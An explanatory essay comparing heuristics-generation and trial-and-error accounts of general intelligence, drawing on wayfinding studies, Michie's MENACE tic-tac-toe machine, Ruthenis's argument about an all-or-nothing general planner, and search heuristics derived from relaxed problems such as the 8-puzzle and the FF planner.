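# Whether general intelligence works by rapidly generating heuristics or by trial-and-error learning

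## What the two accounts say

General intelligence is the ability to do well at a wide range of tasks, including ones that are new to the learner. There are two competing accounts of how it works. On the heuristics-generator account, a generally intelligent mind in a new environment uses what it knows of the environment's structure to work out good rules of thumb, and needs little practice to do so. On the trial-and-error account, a mind becomes competent by trying things and keeping what works, and if it seems to have skipped this process, it went through it earlier or unobserved.

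The paper *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* defines a general agent as one that has similar success across a wide range of tasks, so a system that fails at everything also counts as general. An online essay, *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, instead judges a mind's generality by how much it can learn rather than how much it already knows, which makes generality a matter of degree. François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills is close to this. The dispute between the heuristics and trial-and-error accounts is about generality in this second sense, since both try to explain how a learner gets good at something new.

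### Finding room 308

Suppose someone visiting a hospital for the first time is looking for room 308. The hospital is the environment, taking a door or staircase is an action, and reaching the room is the goal. Most people guess that 308 is on the third floor, go up, and then watch which way the numbers run, rather than try every corridor in turn.

"Rooms that begin with 3 are on the third floor" is a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb that picks out promising options without guaranteeing that they are best. It is also a *prior*, an expectation the visitor has before any experience of this building. Some priors, such as the belief that hospitals have lifts, might not be heuristics.

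*Search* means working through possible actions, or sequences of actions, until one reaches the goal. The visitor can search on foot and, after studying the floor plan, can also search in a *world model*, an internal account of what is in the environment and how it responds to actions. *Problem Solving as Search*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, describes the simplest case, in which the agent uses its representation of the world to find the whole sequence of actions from where it is to where it wants to be before it has to act. Each route the visitor traces mentally, or with a finger on the plan, is a *simulated attempt*.

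Programmers give the word "heuristic" an exact form. Treat each junction in the building as a node. A heuristic function h(n), as *Informed (Heuristic) Search* in the same textbook defines it, takes a node n and returns an estimate of the cost of the cheapest path from n to the goal. If the estimate is never higher than the true cost, the heuristic is "admissible". Say the visitor has reached the right floor and stands at a junction with two doors. Beyond one, room 308 is 40 metres away in a straight line; beyond the other, 25 metres. No real route is shorter than the straight line, so straight-line distance is admissible, and a search that uses it tries the 25-metre door first. That door may open on a dead end. A search without any such estimate ignores the goal until it happens to run into it. (The straight line is what the route would be if there were no walls, and the textbook's older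 *Heuristic Search* page calls this trick of solving a problem with fewer constraints the standard way to construct a heuristic.)

Real visitors do use rules like these. Hölscher, Vrachliotis and Meilinger, in *The Floor Strategy*, filmed twelve people attending a conference in Günne, Germany, while they looked for six places in a complicated multi-level building and said their thoughts aloud. Six had come to the conference at least twice before and six were there for the first time. The researchers told three heuristics apart:

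- the central-point strategy: stick to the parts of the building you know, such as the entrance hall, even if that means a detour;
- the direction strategy: head as directly as possible for the goal's horizontal position, whatever the floor;
- the floor strategy: get to the right floor first, and worry about the horizontal position afterwards.

First-time visitors mostly used the central-point strategy, which repeat visitors almost never used. Repeat visitors took a route they already knew or, if they didn't know one, used the floor strategy, which gave shorter and quicker trips than the other two heuristics. People who used the direction strategy got lost more often, and people who used the central-point strategy walked quickly but took longer routes than necessary.

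This result fits both accounts. The newcomers had a workable rule on their first task, with no practice in the building. Repeat visitors favoured the better rule, the floor strategy, which seems to have come from practice. But Hölscher and colleagues attribute that strategy's advantage to the structure of the problem, since reaching the right floor first reduces a three-dimensional problem to a two-dimensional one. Someone could work that out from a plan without ever getting lost. Some of the strategy's apparent advantage may also come from repeat visitors' knowledge of the building, and the study had only six people in each group.

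### Where good heuristics come from

The phrase "heuristics generator" is one of several descriptions of general intelligence that Thane Ruthenis gives in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), an essay on the safety of advanced AI. He means some component of cognition which, given an environment, "quickly converges towards some guidelines for good performance in it", and does so "without needing a lot of trial-and-error". So a heuristics generator takes in a description or model of a new environment and quickly produces rules for doing well in it. In the hospital, it takes in the plan on the wall and produces the rule "floor first, then follow the numbers".

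The phrase "a lot of" in that gloss leaves room for some trying. In the discussion under the essay, Ruthenis goes further and argues from tic-tac-toe that the core ability needs only knowledge of an environment's structure and no practice in it, simulated or otherwise. One can test the weaker claim by counting attempts, but testing the stronger one requires distinguishing between analysing a plan and mentally trying out routes on it, which is much harder to observe.

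The trial-and-error account goes back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's 1911 "law of effect", which *Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2019) quotes at length. Under this law, when satisfaction closely follows a response, the animal connects that response more firmly with the situation and becomes more likely to repeat it. Discomfort weakens the connection. In trial-and-error learning, the results of a learner's own attempts change its behaviour, making it more likely to repeat what worked. The learner might be a cat in a box, a person in a corridor or a neural network. Reinforcement learning is the machine version, in which a program adjusts its choices to earn more reward.

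Barto distinguishes trial-and-error learning from learning by correction, though people often confuse the two. A porter who tells a visitor "you should have turned left" is giving the right answer. If the visitor only sees on a watch that the trip took ten minutes, that is an evaluation, and the visitor has to try other ways to find out whether any is better. Barto compares this process to natural selection, since both generate a variety of alternatives, try them, and keep the good ones. The alternatives needn't be random and can be very well informed, as long as the learner doesn't completely know the outcome beforehand.

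Trial and error combines search with memory. Once the visitor has found the room, they associate the successful route with the situation "standing in the entrance hall, wanting 308", and next time they need to search less or not at all. Barto calls this "memoized search", after the programming practice of storing a calculation's result to avoid repeating it. The trial-and-error account therefore explains heuristics as the remembered results of earlier searches. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, a study of two programs that worked with large collections of informal rules, Lenat writes, "Heuristics are compiled hindsight." If he is right, people learned the rule "floor first" from many earlier searches that went wrong.

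The basic update of reinforcement learning fits on one line:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the learner's current estimate of how good an option is, r is the reward that the latest attempt brought, and α (the learning rate, between 0 and 1) sets how far the estimate moves towards that reward. Let the option be "turn left out of the lift", with a reward of 1 for reaching the room without a detour and 0 otherwise. The visitor has no idea which way is better, so V starts at 0.5. Take α = 0.2. The visitor turns left and arrives without a detour:

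V = 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

A second success moves V to 0.68. It takes eight successes in a row to push V above 0.9, which is the gradual improvement that people usually have in mind when they think of trial and error. (Tasks where the reward comes only after many steps need a further mechanism for sharing out the credit.)

The formula also allows fast learning. With α = 1, V jumps to the latest reward, so the visitor learns from a single trip, but one unlucky trip erases everything learned before it. If V starts at 0.9, the visitor turns left the first time, with no experience of this building. The update doesn't explain that starting value, which may come from earlier buildings or from a look at the plan. The two accounts disagree about which of these is typical.

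### Where the attempts happen

The same formula applies wherever r comes from, so we have to ask where a learner made its attempts as well as whether it made any. Some happen in the environment, as when the visitor walks down a corridor and finds it leads to the laundry. Some happen in a world model, as when the visitor imagines that corridor, sees from the plan that it ends at the laundry, and drops the idea. Others happened before the task began. For a person, that means in other buildings, during upbringing and, further back, during the evolution of a brain that is good at finding its way around. For a neural network, it means during training.

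Simulated attempts are hard to classify. A visitor who traces six routes on the plan and keeps the best one has made six attempts in a model but none in the building. Barto clearly counts this as trial and error. His example of such learning is Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which played simulated games against itself and used the results to adjust its rule for choosing moves. A defender of the heuristics generator can accept this and reply that the six routes were already sensible, and that whatever picked them out of the hundreds on the plan contributed most to finding a good one.

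Earlier experience can make the two accounts hard to tell apart by watching behavior. For example, two visitors to a hospital might both walk straight to room 308. One has worked in a dozen hospitals with the same numbering and layout, and repeats what worked there. The other has never been in a hospital, but reads the plan for a minute and works out a route. Their walks would take the same time. Ruthenis concedes the point in a case where it counts against his own side. He writes that a language model playing a newly invented game well "doesn't prove much", since the game may lie very close to a couple of games in the model's training data.

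Trial and error also doesn't show that someone lacks a good heuristics generator. A visitor who wanders for half an hour in a building with no floor plan or signs may have an excellent one but too little information for it to work with. Wandering would then be how the visitor learns the layout, and good rules might follow once the layout is clear.

Some critics of Ruthenis trace all knowledge to earlier experience. One commenter under his essay argues that "even abstracted knowledge is derived from experience, whether actual or imagined". On this view, if someone tells you the layout, somebody had to walk it or draw it first. This is probably true, but if any experience by anyone at any time counts as trial and error, no observation could count against the trial-and-error account. The dispute is meaningful only if one asks of each case how many attempts the learner needed, where they took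 place, and who or what supplied the heuristics.

### What each account predicts

With that bookkeeping in place, the accounts do come apart in four respects.

| | Heuristics generator | Trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | Well above chance, if the learner knows the structure | Near chance, unless earlier attempts left a prior that happens to fit |
| Learning curve | An early jump, then small refinements | A gradual climb as errors thin out, at a pace that depends on the learning rate |
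| Transfer to new tasks | Good wherever the learner knows the structure, even if the right action is the opposite of the old one | Good in proportion to the resemblance to past tasks; old habits persist where a new task only looks similar |
| Being told the rules | A large gain at once | Little gain before practice, unless the learner has already learned to use such instructions or can rehearse in a model |

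Most of the disagreement is about the conditions in the table. Defenders of trial and error can attribute a learner's immediate success to a helpful prior, and defenders of the heuristics generator can attribute poor performance to the learner not knowing the structure. A good test rules out both explanations by giving the learner the full structure and making past habits useless or harmful. In the hospital example, this would mean numbering the rooms in the order the builders finished them and posting that rule on a sign at the door. An experienced visitor who still went to the third floor for room 308 would be relying on habit.

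*Sample efficiency*, the usual measure of learning speed, is how few interactions with an environment a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. It can mislead here because it counts only attempts in the environment. A program that makes ten real attempts and a million simulated ones has excellent sample efficiency, even though it has made more than a million attempts.

The essay *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* illustrates transfer by comparing Alice, who is new in town and memorises the route to each place she needs, with Beth, who studies a map. Alice may be faster on her own routes, but Beth does better everywhere else. Beth could also have built up her map by months of driving around, so the example doesn't necessarily contrast a trial-and-error learner with a heuristics generator. Good transfer is evidence that a learner has a model of the environment, but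 it doesn't show how the learner acquired that model, or whether the learner plans with it by analysis or by simulated attempts.

One wayfinding study offers a little evidence about the effect of being told the rules. Hölscher, Büchner, Meilinger and Strube (2007), in *Map Use and Wayfinding Strategies in a Multi-building Ensemble*, had 32 people look for eight goals in a complex with two distinct vertical sections. Newcomers used the floor maps on the walls more often than people who knew the complex, but the people who knew it still generally did better. This is only slight evidence against humans having a strong heuristics generator, because the newcomers couldn't take the maps with them and may have had trouble remembering the layout rather than drawing conclusions from it.

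The best rule also differed from the one in Günne, because in this complex it worked better to move across into the right section first and then change floors. A visitor who had learned "floor first" from experience elsewhere would have started with the worse rule, whereas one who reasoned from the layout might have seen that the sections mattered more.

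## Tic-tac-toe learned from the rules and learned by reinforcement

Ruthenis's main example of a heuristics generator at work is a thought experiment about tic-tac-toe, from the discussion under his essay. In it, you have lost all memory of the game. Someone explains the rules and tells you that in an hour you will play a few rounds against a machine that moves at random. Until then you can think as much as you like, but you have nobody to practise against. Ruthenis expects you to win easily, and asks how that is possible.

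An obvious answer is that you would spend the hour playing games in your head, which would be trial and error in a world model. Ruthenis agrees that you would do some of this, but he doesn't think it is the main reason you would win. Your imaginary games wouldn't begin with random moves. You would look over the rules first and quickly work out a few heuristics, such as that the centre is a good square, and these would already guide the first game you imagined. (John Wentworth, another writer on AI safety, makes the same point about general-purpose search.)

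### Heuristics from the rules alone

You can derive the centre heuristic by counting winning lines, without imagining any games. A tic-tac-toe board has eight winning lines: three rows, three columns and two diagonals. The centre lies on four of them, each corner on three and each edge square on two. A player who takes the centre therefore has the most ways to complete a line and blocks the opponent from four of the eight.

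Every opening leads to a draw if both sides play perfectly, but a corner opening gives the opponent more ways to make a losing mistake than a centre opening does. After a corner opening, only a reply in the centre holds the draw, and the other seven replies lose to good play. After a centre opening, the four corners hold the draw and the four edges lose. An edge opening also leaves four safe replies and four losing ones. So a random mover gives you a forced win seven times in eight if you open in a corner, and only half the time if you open in the centre. The line count wrongly ranks the centre above the corners because it ignores the opponent's replies, and accounting for them requires following sequences of moves. It does give you a safe rule, which is that taking the centre on your first turn whenever it is free never turns a drawn game into a lost one, whether you go first or second.

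Two more useful rules follow directly from the object of the game. A player who can complete a line should do so, and one who can't should block a line the opponent could complete next turn. In *Machine Learning Explained*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks simulated a player that followed these two rules and otherwise moved at random. Going first against a random player, it won 86% of its games, drew 10% and lost 4%. Going first is a big advantage, so even a player who makes only random moves wins 59% of games and loses 28% when starting against another random player. Ruthenis doesn't say who starts in his thought experiment, and winning handily would be much less impressive for the player who does.

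It is unclear whether you can reach these rules without simulating any attempts. To see why you need to block, you have to imagine your opponent's next move, which is a very short simulated attempt. To see the value of a fork, a move that makes two threats at once, you have to imagine the fork, the block and the winning move that follows. Ruthenis doesn't say at what point analysis turns into trying things out. This matters only for his stronger claim, that the core ability needs no practice even in simulation. That claim holds for the line count but looks doubtful for any rule that depends on what the opponent does.

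The thought experiment is also only a prediction. Someone who forgot tic-tac-toe would still know what a row is, how to take turns and why to block an opponent, and may have learned all of that by trial and error. Experimenters can get a little closer to the imagined situation by inventing new board games.

### A machine made of matchboxes

Donald Michie worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, during the Second World War. By 1960 he was a lecturer in surgical science at Edinburgh with little hope of getting time on a computer, so he built a learning machine out of matchboxes. He called it MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine.

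Each box stands for one position that MENACE can face on its turn, and holds beads in several colours, one colour for each square it could take. A human operator finds the box that matches the board, draws a bead at random and plays the square of that colour. MENACE always goes first. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) gives the number of boxes as 287, but Brooks counts 304, as do the other people he found who had rebuilt the machine. Michie kept the number small by treating rotations and reflections of a position as the same position. Otherwise, by Brooks's count, MENACE would need 2,201 boxes.

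The operator leaves the boxes open until the game ends and then applies the reward rule:

- after a loss, remove the bead that MENACE drew from each open box;
- after a draw, put each bead back with one more of the same colour;
- after a win, put each bead back with three more.

The box for the opening move starts with four beads of each colour, the boxes for the second move with three, those for the third with two and those for the fourth with one. Adding or removing one bead therefore changes the odds more in the later boxes. Michie wanted this because later choices in a lost game are more likely to have caused the defeat.

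Oliver Child describes a typical early game in Chalkdust's *Menace*, an article in a mathematics magazine. MENACE opened on the top edge and its opponent took the centre. MENACE then took the top-left corner, threatening to complete the top row, and the opponent blocked in the top right. This gave the opponent two squares on a diagonal, so MENACE needed the bottom-left corner. It drew the bead for the left edge instead, and lost. With Michie's starting numbers, the defeat changes the three boxes like this:

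| MENACE's move | Beads for that move, before | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top edge | 4 of 12 | 33% | 27% |
| Top-left corner | 3 of 12 | 25% | 18% |
| Left edge (the blunder) | 2 of 10 | 20% | 11% |

The next time MENACE reaches the last of these positions, the chance that it blocks will be 2 in 9, or 22%, up from 20%. A person who had lost that way would probably block every time after that, whichever line was threatened. The change in MENACE doesn't affect its play on other lines, or even in other positions with the same gap on the same diagonal, because those positions have their own boxes. Brooks points out that nothing in the machine represents "three in a row."

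### How many games MENACE needed

The usual estimate is that MENACE needed a couple of hundred games to learn tic-tac-toe. Gardner (1962), in *How to build a game-learning machine*, reports that Michie played 220 games against it over two days. After 17 games, MENACE had abandoned every opening except the corner. (Gardner writes "17 moves", but he must mean games, since MENACE had to lose at least eight beads from its opening box and could lose only one per game.) After the 20th game it was drawing consistently, so Michie tried unsound moves to trap it. These worked until MENACE learned to deal with them, and Michie stopped after losing eight games out of ten.

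Trial and error led to the corner, which gives a careless opponent the most ways to lose, even though the centre lies on more lines. I wouldn't read much into one tournament, however, because a few unlucky early games could have emptied the opening box of the other two colours of bead.

Brooks doubts the figure of 220. MENACE did not do so well after so few games in his simulations or in the others he found, and he suspects that Michie trained it on carefully chosen games and then played rather randomly against it. Michie writes that learning against random play is "enormously more difficult" and slower than learning against an expert, because an expert's replies keep the machine within a small part of the possible games. In Brooks's simulations, MENACE took about 200 games against a perfect opponent to learn to draw every time. Against an opponent that made a quarter of its moves at random,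 it was getting good at avoiding defeat after about 400 games and was still improving slowly after 4,000.

Brooks also froze the learning after 4,000 games and tested each version of MENACE against all three opponents. The table gives wins, draws and losses as percentages, with the listed player always going first.

| Player | Against random play | Against perfect play | Against play that is 25% random |
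|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 59 / 13 / 28 | 0 / 24 / 76 | 27 / 19 / 53 |
| Win, else block, else random | 86 / 10 / 4 | 0 / 82 / 18 | 51 / 37 / 13 |
| MENACE, trained on random play | 86 / 8 / 6 | 0 / 28 / 72 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| MENACE, trained on perfect play | 71 / 15 / 14 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 38 / 48 / 14 |
| MENACE, trained on 25% random play | 90 / 8 / 2 | 0 / 99 / 1 | 56 / 42 / 2 |

Ruthenis's imagined opponent moves at random, so the fairest comparison is with the MENACE that trained on random play. It needed 4,000 games to win as often as a player with two rules and no practice. Someone who imagined one game a minute would play sixty in the hour. If people learned from imagined games as slowly as MENACE learns from real ones, the hour would help them little, so Ruthenis is right that they must be doing something else.

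The MENACE that trained against a partly random opponent eventually did better than the two rules in every column. But what MENACE learned depended heavily on its opponent. After 4,000 games against random play, it lost to a perfect player almost as often as it had with no training. Child's version also still made irrational moves after hundreds of games against a random program, because the program had so often failed to exploit them. When he trained it against a perfect program, it lost so often that the opening box ran out of beads. He had to add more, which slowed its learning.

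Matchbox machines also need more games as the number of positions grows. Gardner designed a smaller game, hexapawn, with three pawns on each side of a 3 × 3 board. A machine with 24 boxes was playing it perfectly after 36 games, 11 of which it lost. After each loss, the operator removed only the bead for the machine's last move, and wins earned no reward. Someone who knows the two tic-tac-toe rules can use them at once on a 4 × 4 board where the aim is four in a row, whereas MENACE would need a new set of boxes and have to start again.

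### Where MENACE's structure came from

MENACE didn't learn everything by trial and error, because Michie did a good deal of analysis before its first game. He worked out which positions were equivalent, put in beads only for legal moves and decided how large the rewards should be. Brooks stresses that learning could change only the numbers of beads, 1,087 of them in his version, and not the structure Michie had designed. The operator or the human opponent also had to recognise when someone had won.

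But MENACE is an unusually weak trial-and-error learner, since it treats every position separately. Samuel's checkers program scored positions by more than thirty measures and adjusted the weight of each, so what it learned from one position could affect its choices in many others. A tic-tac-toe program could do the same with a measure such as "lines where I have two and the third is empty", and would surely need far fewer than 4,000 games. But Samuel chose his measures himself, and someone would have to think of this one too. MENACE's slowness is evidence against learning without useful concepts, but it leaves open whether a learner could also acquire those concepts by trial and error.

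### A planner that keeps up with the world model

Ruthenis uses tic-tac-toe to support a more general argument. When a mind learns about something entirely new, its world model gains a new region. Its existing rules for choosing actions were developed for the old regions and don't cover this one. It can learn new rules by practising, or it can use a planner that needs only knowledge of the region's structure and so "scales as fast as the world-model". Ruthenis identifies general intelligence with such a planner. He thinks a mind without one can't use a new concept until it has learned from experience what to do with it.

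This argument correctly separates having a model from being able to use it. A visitor could memorise a hospital's floor plan and still be unable to work out a route. But a planner that accepts any model isn't rare or difficult to build. Tic-tac-toe has a few hundred thousand possible games, so a short program that takes the rules as input can search them all and play perfectly the first time. The same program would accept the rules of chess, but it couldn't choose a first move in any practical amount of time. Ruthenis could fairly call this kind of search a huge number of simulated attempts rather than analysis. His argument therefore needs a planner that is efficient as well as general, and it doesn't explain how one would work.

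Ruthenis's chief critic in the discussion makes a similar point using AIXI, an idealised agent that plans with every computable model of its environment. Nobody can run AIXI itself, only approximations, and the critic knows of no case where switching to an approximation brought gains comparable to those from other improvements. The critic thinks this is because general planning methods are simple, old and inefficient, and progress comes mostly from accumulating better concepts and heuristics for them to work with.

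Ruthenis answers that a general planner is useful only once it has a complicated world model and a large stock of heuristics. It is overkill for simple problems, so nobody should expect early or small systems to benefit from it. This may be true, but it supports the critic at least as much, because if the planner does little until enough knowledge has built up, the knowledge may account for most of the improvement.

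### Whether the ability is all-or-nothing

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis claims that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't, with nothing in between. He compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness, the property of being able to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. In the discussion, he also argues that a mind has to be Turing-complete to be able to model any possible environment. He describes general intelligence as the planner that can use any model such a mind builds, and says it is all-or-nothing because Turing-completeness is all-or-nothing.

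If he is right, the abilities of AI systems should jump once training produces such a planner. He allows for some delay, since humans spent thousands of years as hunter-gatherers after their brains reached modern size, and the first AI system with a general planner might give it little computing power or seldom use it. But he fears the delay could be as short as a few steps of a single training run, because developers already train systems with far more computation than a minimal general planner would need.

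The analogy with Turing-completeness doesn't establish that ability would jump. Whether a planner can accept any model may well be a yes-or-no matter, but how good its plans are in the time available is a matter of degree. The exhaustive search program can accept any model, yet it is useless at chess. Ruthenis himself lists ways general minds can differ, including working memory, computing power and how often they use their general reasoning. His argument for a jump needs the separate premise that the planner would have ample resources as soon as it appeared, which could be true, but the analogy gives no reason to think so.

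The critic also objects to the analogy between general intelligence and Turing-completeness. Even very simple systems can be Turing-complete, and that doesn't make useful programs any easier to find. If intelligence is similar, AI systems may have passed the threshold decades ago without anyone noticing a jump. The critic adds that people once thought logic, planning, strategy games and language all required some general core, but engineers then managed each of them separately.

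Another commenter accepts that there is a threshold but expects systems to reach it through steady improvement, for instance as their learned heuristics become more general, with no sudden change in what they can do. Ruthenis replies that a system past the threshold could build new concepts on its earlier ones without outside feedback, and so would start to improve itself. The commenter doesn't see why this would be much more powerful than existing feedback loops, such as researchers using AI to build better AI. Ruthenis points to programs that predict how proteins fold better than any method people had devised by hand, as evidence that existing data contain answers people have missed. But those programs are neural networks that engineers trained on many examples, so they support his claim about the data without showing that a mind could find the answers by abstract reasoning.

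The same commenter suggests removing every mention of some scientific field from an AI system's training data, then giving the system the problems that led people to develop the field and testing whether the system can reinvent it. The result would also be relevant to Ruthenis's claim that language models only fill in stored patterns.

### Animals, language and culture

Ruthenis thinks other animals lack a general planner. When an animal finds a new kind of fruit, he says, it eats some, likes or dislikes the taste, and learns at the same time what the fruit is and whether to eat it. A person can hear a description of a new game and work out how to play it well before trying it.

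The critic replies that this comparison is unfair because nobody can explain the rules of a game to an animal. Even an ape with an excellent general planner would have to learn by watching, experimenting and extending the concepts it already had. This objection succeeds against the tic-tac-toe example, which tests both planning and the ability to understand a verbal description. An animal would fail because it couldn't understand the description, even if it could plan well. The critic also says there is good evidence that animals form new abstractions when a situation calls for them, but gives no examples in the exchange.

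The critic attributes humans' lead over other animals to language and culture. Other animals also learn from experience, but most of what each one learns is lost when it dies. Humans can pass on what they learn, so useful concepts and methods accumulate gradually over generations without any new kind of planner. Ruthenis answers that language and culture depend on the planner, because there is no point in acquiring abstract concepts you can't plan with. He therefore regards "animals lack culture" and "animals lack culture and a general planner" as the same explanation. The critic prefers the first because it assumes less.

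Ruthenis's answer works only if ordinary animal planning can't use concepts acquired through language, which is the point in dispute. He also conceded earlier in the exchange that animals might have the general algorithm and run it on poorer material, because weak general intelligence is very hard to tell apart from sophisticated habits. If they do, the gap between humans and animals is no longer evidence for an all-or-nothing ability.

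The critic's account has its own gap, because it doesn't explain why only humans have developed such an elaborate culture if many species have what language requires. One commenter suggests that our ancestors had a small initial advantage in thinking, and that genes and culture then reinforced each other. Another credits human hands, which are so good for using tools that greater intelligence benefited us more than it did other animals. Either explanation could be true without a sharp threshold, but neither commenter offers a way to test theirs.

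The argument from culture also applies to the person with an hour to think. Brooks notes that long before children learn tic-tac-toe, they know what a row is and that it can run in any direction. Language adds ideas such as "game", "turn" and "opponent". So the person makes no attempts at tic-tac-toe before the first round but has years of experience with the ideas in its rules. This explains why they understand the rules so quickly, but doesn't fully explain how they get from "three in a row wins" to "block the diagonal" without being told. Ruthenis is right that this step needs some kind of reasoning. The critic would call it planning with learned concepts, and thinks animals do it too.

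### Building narrow problem-solvers

An intermediate view is that general intelligence is a procedure for building narrow problem-solvers. After an hour's thought about tic-tac-toe, you might have a short list of rules: win if you can, block if you must, otherwise take the centre or a corner. The list is useless for anything except tic-tac-toe and very similar games, but your ability to write such lists for different games is general. MENACE fits this view too: Michie is the general intelligence, and the matchboxes are the narrow problem-solver he built.

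Ruthenis comes close to this view when he describes general intelligence as an algorithm for systematically deriving useful improvements. The critic objects that such general procedures as the scientific method contribute little by themselves, and that most progress comes from the specific things people learn by using them. The intermediate view can accept both claims, because a builder may be simple and general and still need a lot of time, material and practice to build anything good. Michie designed the boxes by analysis, then adjusted the beads over 220 games.

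This view predicts very little. It fits both a builder that needs an hour's thought and one that needs 4,000 games, so it doesn't settle the original dispute about which is typical.

A related view is that intelligence is learning within a lifetime. Evolution, on this account, supplies a general learning algorithm, and people acquire nearly all specific knowledge and skill after birth. This allows for both habits that form slowly and quick reasoning, since a learner could spend years acquiring concepts and then combine them in minutes. The games you played as a child would count among the attempts behind your performance in Ruthenis's experiment, even if you had forgotten them, but evolution's trials and errors would not.

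## Programs that derive heuristics from a description of the problem

Since the 1970s, computer scientists have had a partial answer to how the efficient general planner in Ruthenis's argument could work. Their programs take a formal description of a problem, remove some of its constraints to get a *relaxed problem*, solve that, and use the cost of the solution to guide a search in the original. *Generating Admissible Heuristics by Criticizing Solutions to Relaxed Models* (Hansson, Mayer and Yung, 1985) describes this as simplifying the problem, solving the simpler version, and treating its solution as advice. A program that does this for any problem it receives is a heuristics generator, and anyone can see from its code how much of the work is derivation and how much is trial and error.

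### Crossing out rules in the 8-puzzle

The textbook example is the 8-puzzle, a 3 × 3 frame that holds eight numbered tiles and one empty square. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the empty square. The shortest solution from this start takes 26 moves:

```
Start      Goal
7 2 4      _ 1 2
5 _ 6      3 4 5
8 3 1      6 7 8
```

A blind search would try every sequence of one move, then every sequence of two, and so on. A*, an algorithm that Hart, Nilsson and Raphael published in 1968, gives each position n a score:

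f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of moves it took to reach n, and h(n) is a heuristic estimate of the number remaining. A* repeatedly takes the position with the lowest score and *expands* it, which means listing the positions one move away and scoring them. If h is admissible (never too high), A* finds a shortest solution.

The heuristic comes from the rule for moving a tile. A tile can move from square X to square Y if X is next to Y and Y is empty. Crossing out parts of this rule gives three relaxed puzzles:

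- Without either condition, a tile can jump to any square, occupied or not. Each tile that is out of place needs one move, so h is the number of misplaced tiles, which is 8 for the start above.
- Without "Y is empty", a tile can slide over other tiles. It needs as many moves as there are rows and columns between it and its goal. The total for all the tiles is the "Manhattan distance". For tiles 1 to 8 it is 3 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 18.
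- Without "X is next to Y", any tile can jump into the empty square. The start above then takes 8 jumps.

*Heuristics* (2005), a set of lecture slides from the National University of Singapore, derives the misplaced-tiles and Manhattan heuristics in this way. Dhesi, in a course presentation that uses the same board, adds one based on jumps into the empty square. None of these estimates can be too high, because every legal solution to the real puzzle is also legal in the relaxed one. Deriving them doesn't require solving any 8-puzzles.

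The difference between 8 and 18 affects the search from the first move. Sliding the 3, the 5 or the 6 into the centre brings that tile one step closer to its goal, so the Manhattan distance falls to 17 and the position scores 1 + 17 = 18. Sliding the 2 takes it one step further away and scores 1 + 19 = 20, so A* expands that position only when no lower-scoring one remains. If h counts misplaced tiles, all four moves score 1 + 8 = 9, so the heuristic doesn't help A* choose among them.

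Russell and Norvig measured the effect in *Solving Problems by Searching*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They took 100 random puzzles for each solution length and averaged the number of positions each method generated. Their blind method was iterative deepening, which searches to a fixed depth and restarts with a greater depth if it fails.

| Moves in the shortest solution | Blind search | A*, misplaced tiles | A*, Manhattan distance |
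|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 112 | 13 | 12 |
| 8 | 6,384 | 39 | 25 |
| 12 | 3,644,035 | 227 | 73 |
| 16 | – | 1,301 | 211 |
| 20 | – | 7,276 | 676 |
| 24 | – | 39,135 | 1,641 |

The figure for blind search at 12 moves is probably a misprint for about 364,000. It is 77 times the figure for 10 moves, although every earlier increase of two moves multiplied the count by only 6 to 11. Russell and Norvig also estimate that blind search grows by a factor of 2.78 per move, which implies a few hundred thousand positions at 12 moves. They write that Manhattan distance makes the search 50,000 times more efficient at this length, but the true factor is more likely 5,000.

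The same textbook explains how a program could learn a heuristic from experience. The program would solve many puzzles, count the misplaced tiles in each position and record how far that position was from the goal. If positions with five misplaced tiles were 14 moves away on average, the program would use 14 as its estimate for such positions. The program learns this number by trial and error, but a person had the idea of counting misplaced tiles. The learned estimate is sometimes too high, so A* can no longer guarantee a shortest solution.

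### Planners that relax any problem

In the 8-puzzle, a person decided which conditions to cross out. A program can avoid this decision by ignoring the same kind of constraint in every problem. In *classical planning*, a problem consists of the facts that hold at the start, the facts that should hold at the end, and a set of actions. Each action has a list of facts it requires, a list of facts it makes true, and a "delete list" of facts it makes false. For example, driving a van from the depot to the shop adds "van at shop" and deletes "van at depot".

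The planner FF, short for Fast-Forward, ignores the delete lists. Hoffmann and Nebel presented FF in *The FF Planning System* (2001) and took this relaxation from an earlier planner, HSP. In the relaxed problem, a van that has driven to the shop is also still at the depot. Facts stay true once they become true, which makes the problem much easier. FF finds a plan for the relaxed problem and uses the number of actions in that plan as its heuristic.

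Finding the shortest relaxed plan is still too slow in general. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works*, a later study of the method, cites a proof that the task is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it in a manageable time as problems grow. FF therefore uses a relaxed plan that may be longer than necessary. *The Metric-FF Planning System*, which extends FF to problems with numbers, describes how FF then searches. From its current state, FF searches one action ahead, then two, and so on, until it finds a state with a lower heuristic value. It adds the actions that lead there to its plan and continues from that state. It doesn't go back to undo these actions, so it can end up in a dead end.

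FF outperformed every other fully automatic system at the AIPS-2000 planning competition without any practice in the problem domains. This is good evidence that one fixed procedure can supply useful heuristics for many environments. But FF needs a complete and correct description of each environment, and its search works best where a better state is usually only a few actions away. *The Metric-FF Planning System* notes that this is true of many of the benchmarks.

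ABSOLVER goes further and chooses its own relaxations. Mostow and Prieditis, who described it in *Discovering Admissible Search Heuristics by Abstracting and Optimizing* (1989), thought it was the first program to generate heuristics that guarantee shortest solutions. The first version worked by trying every combination of the changes in its catalogue, which was impractical for most problems because there were far too many combinations. *Machine Discovery of Effective Admissible Heuristics* (Prieditis, 1993) describes a more selective successor, Absolver II. Its catalogue held seven ways to remove detail from a problem, such as dropping a precondition or replacing a set of objects by their number, and six ways to make the resulting problem quicker to solve.

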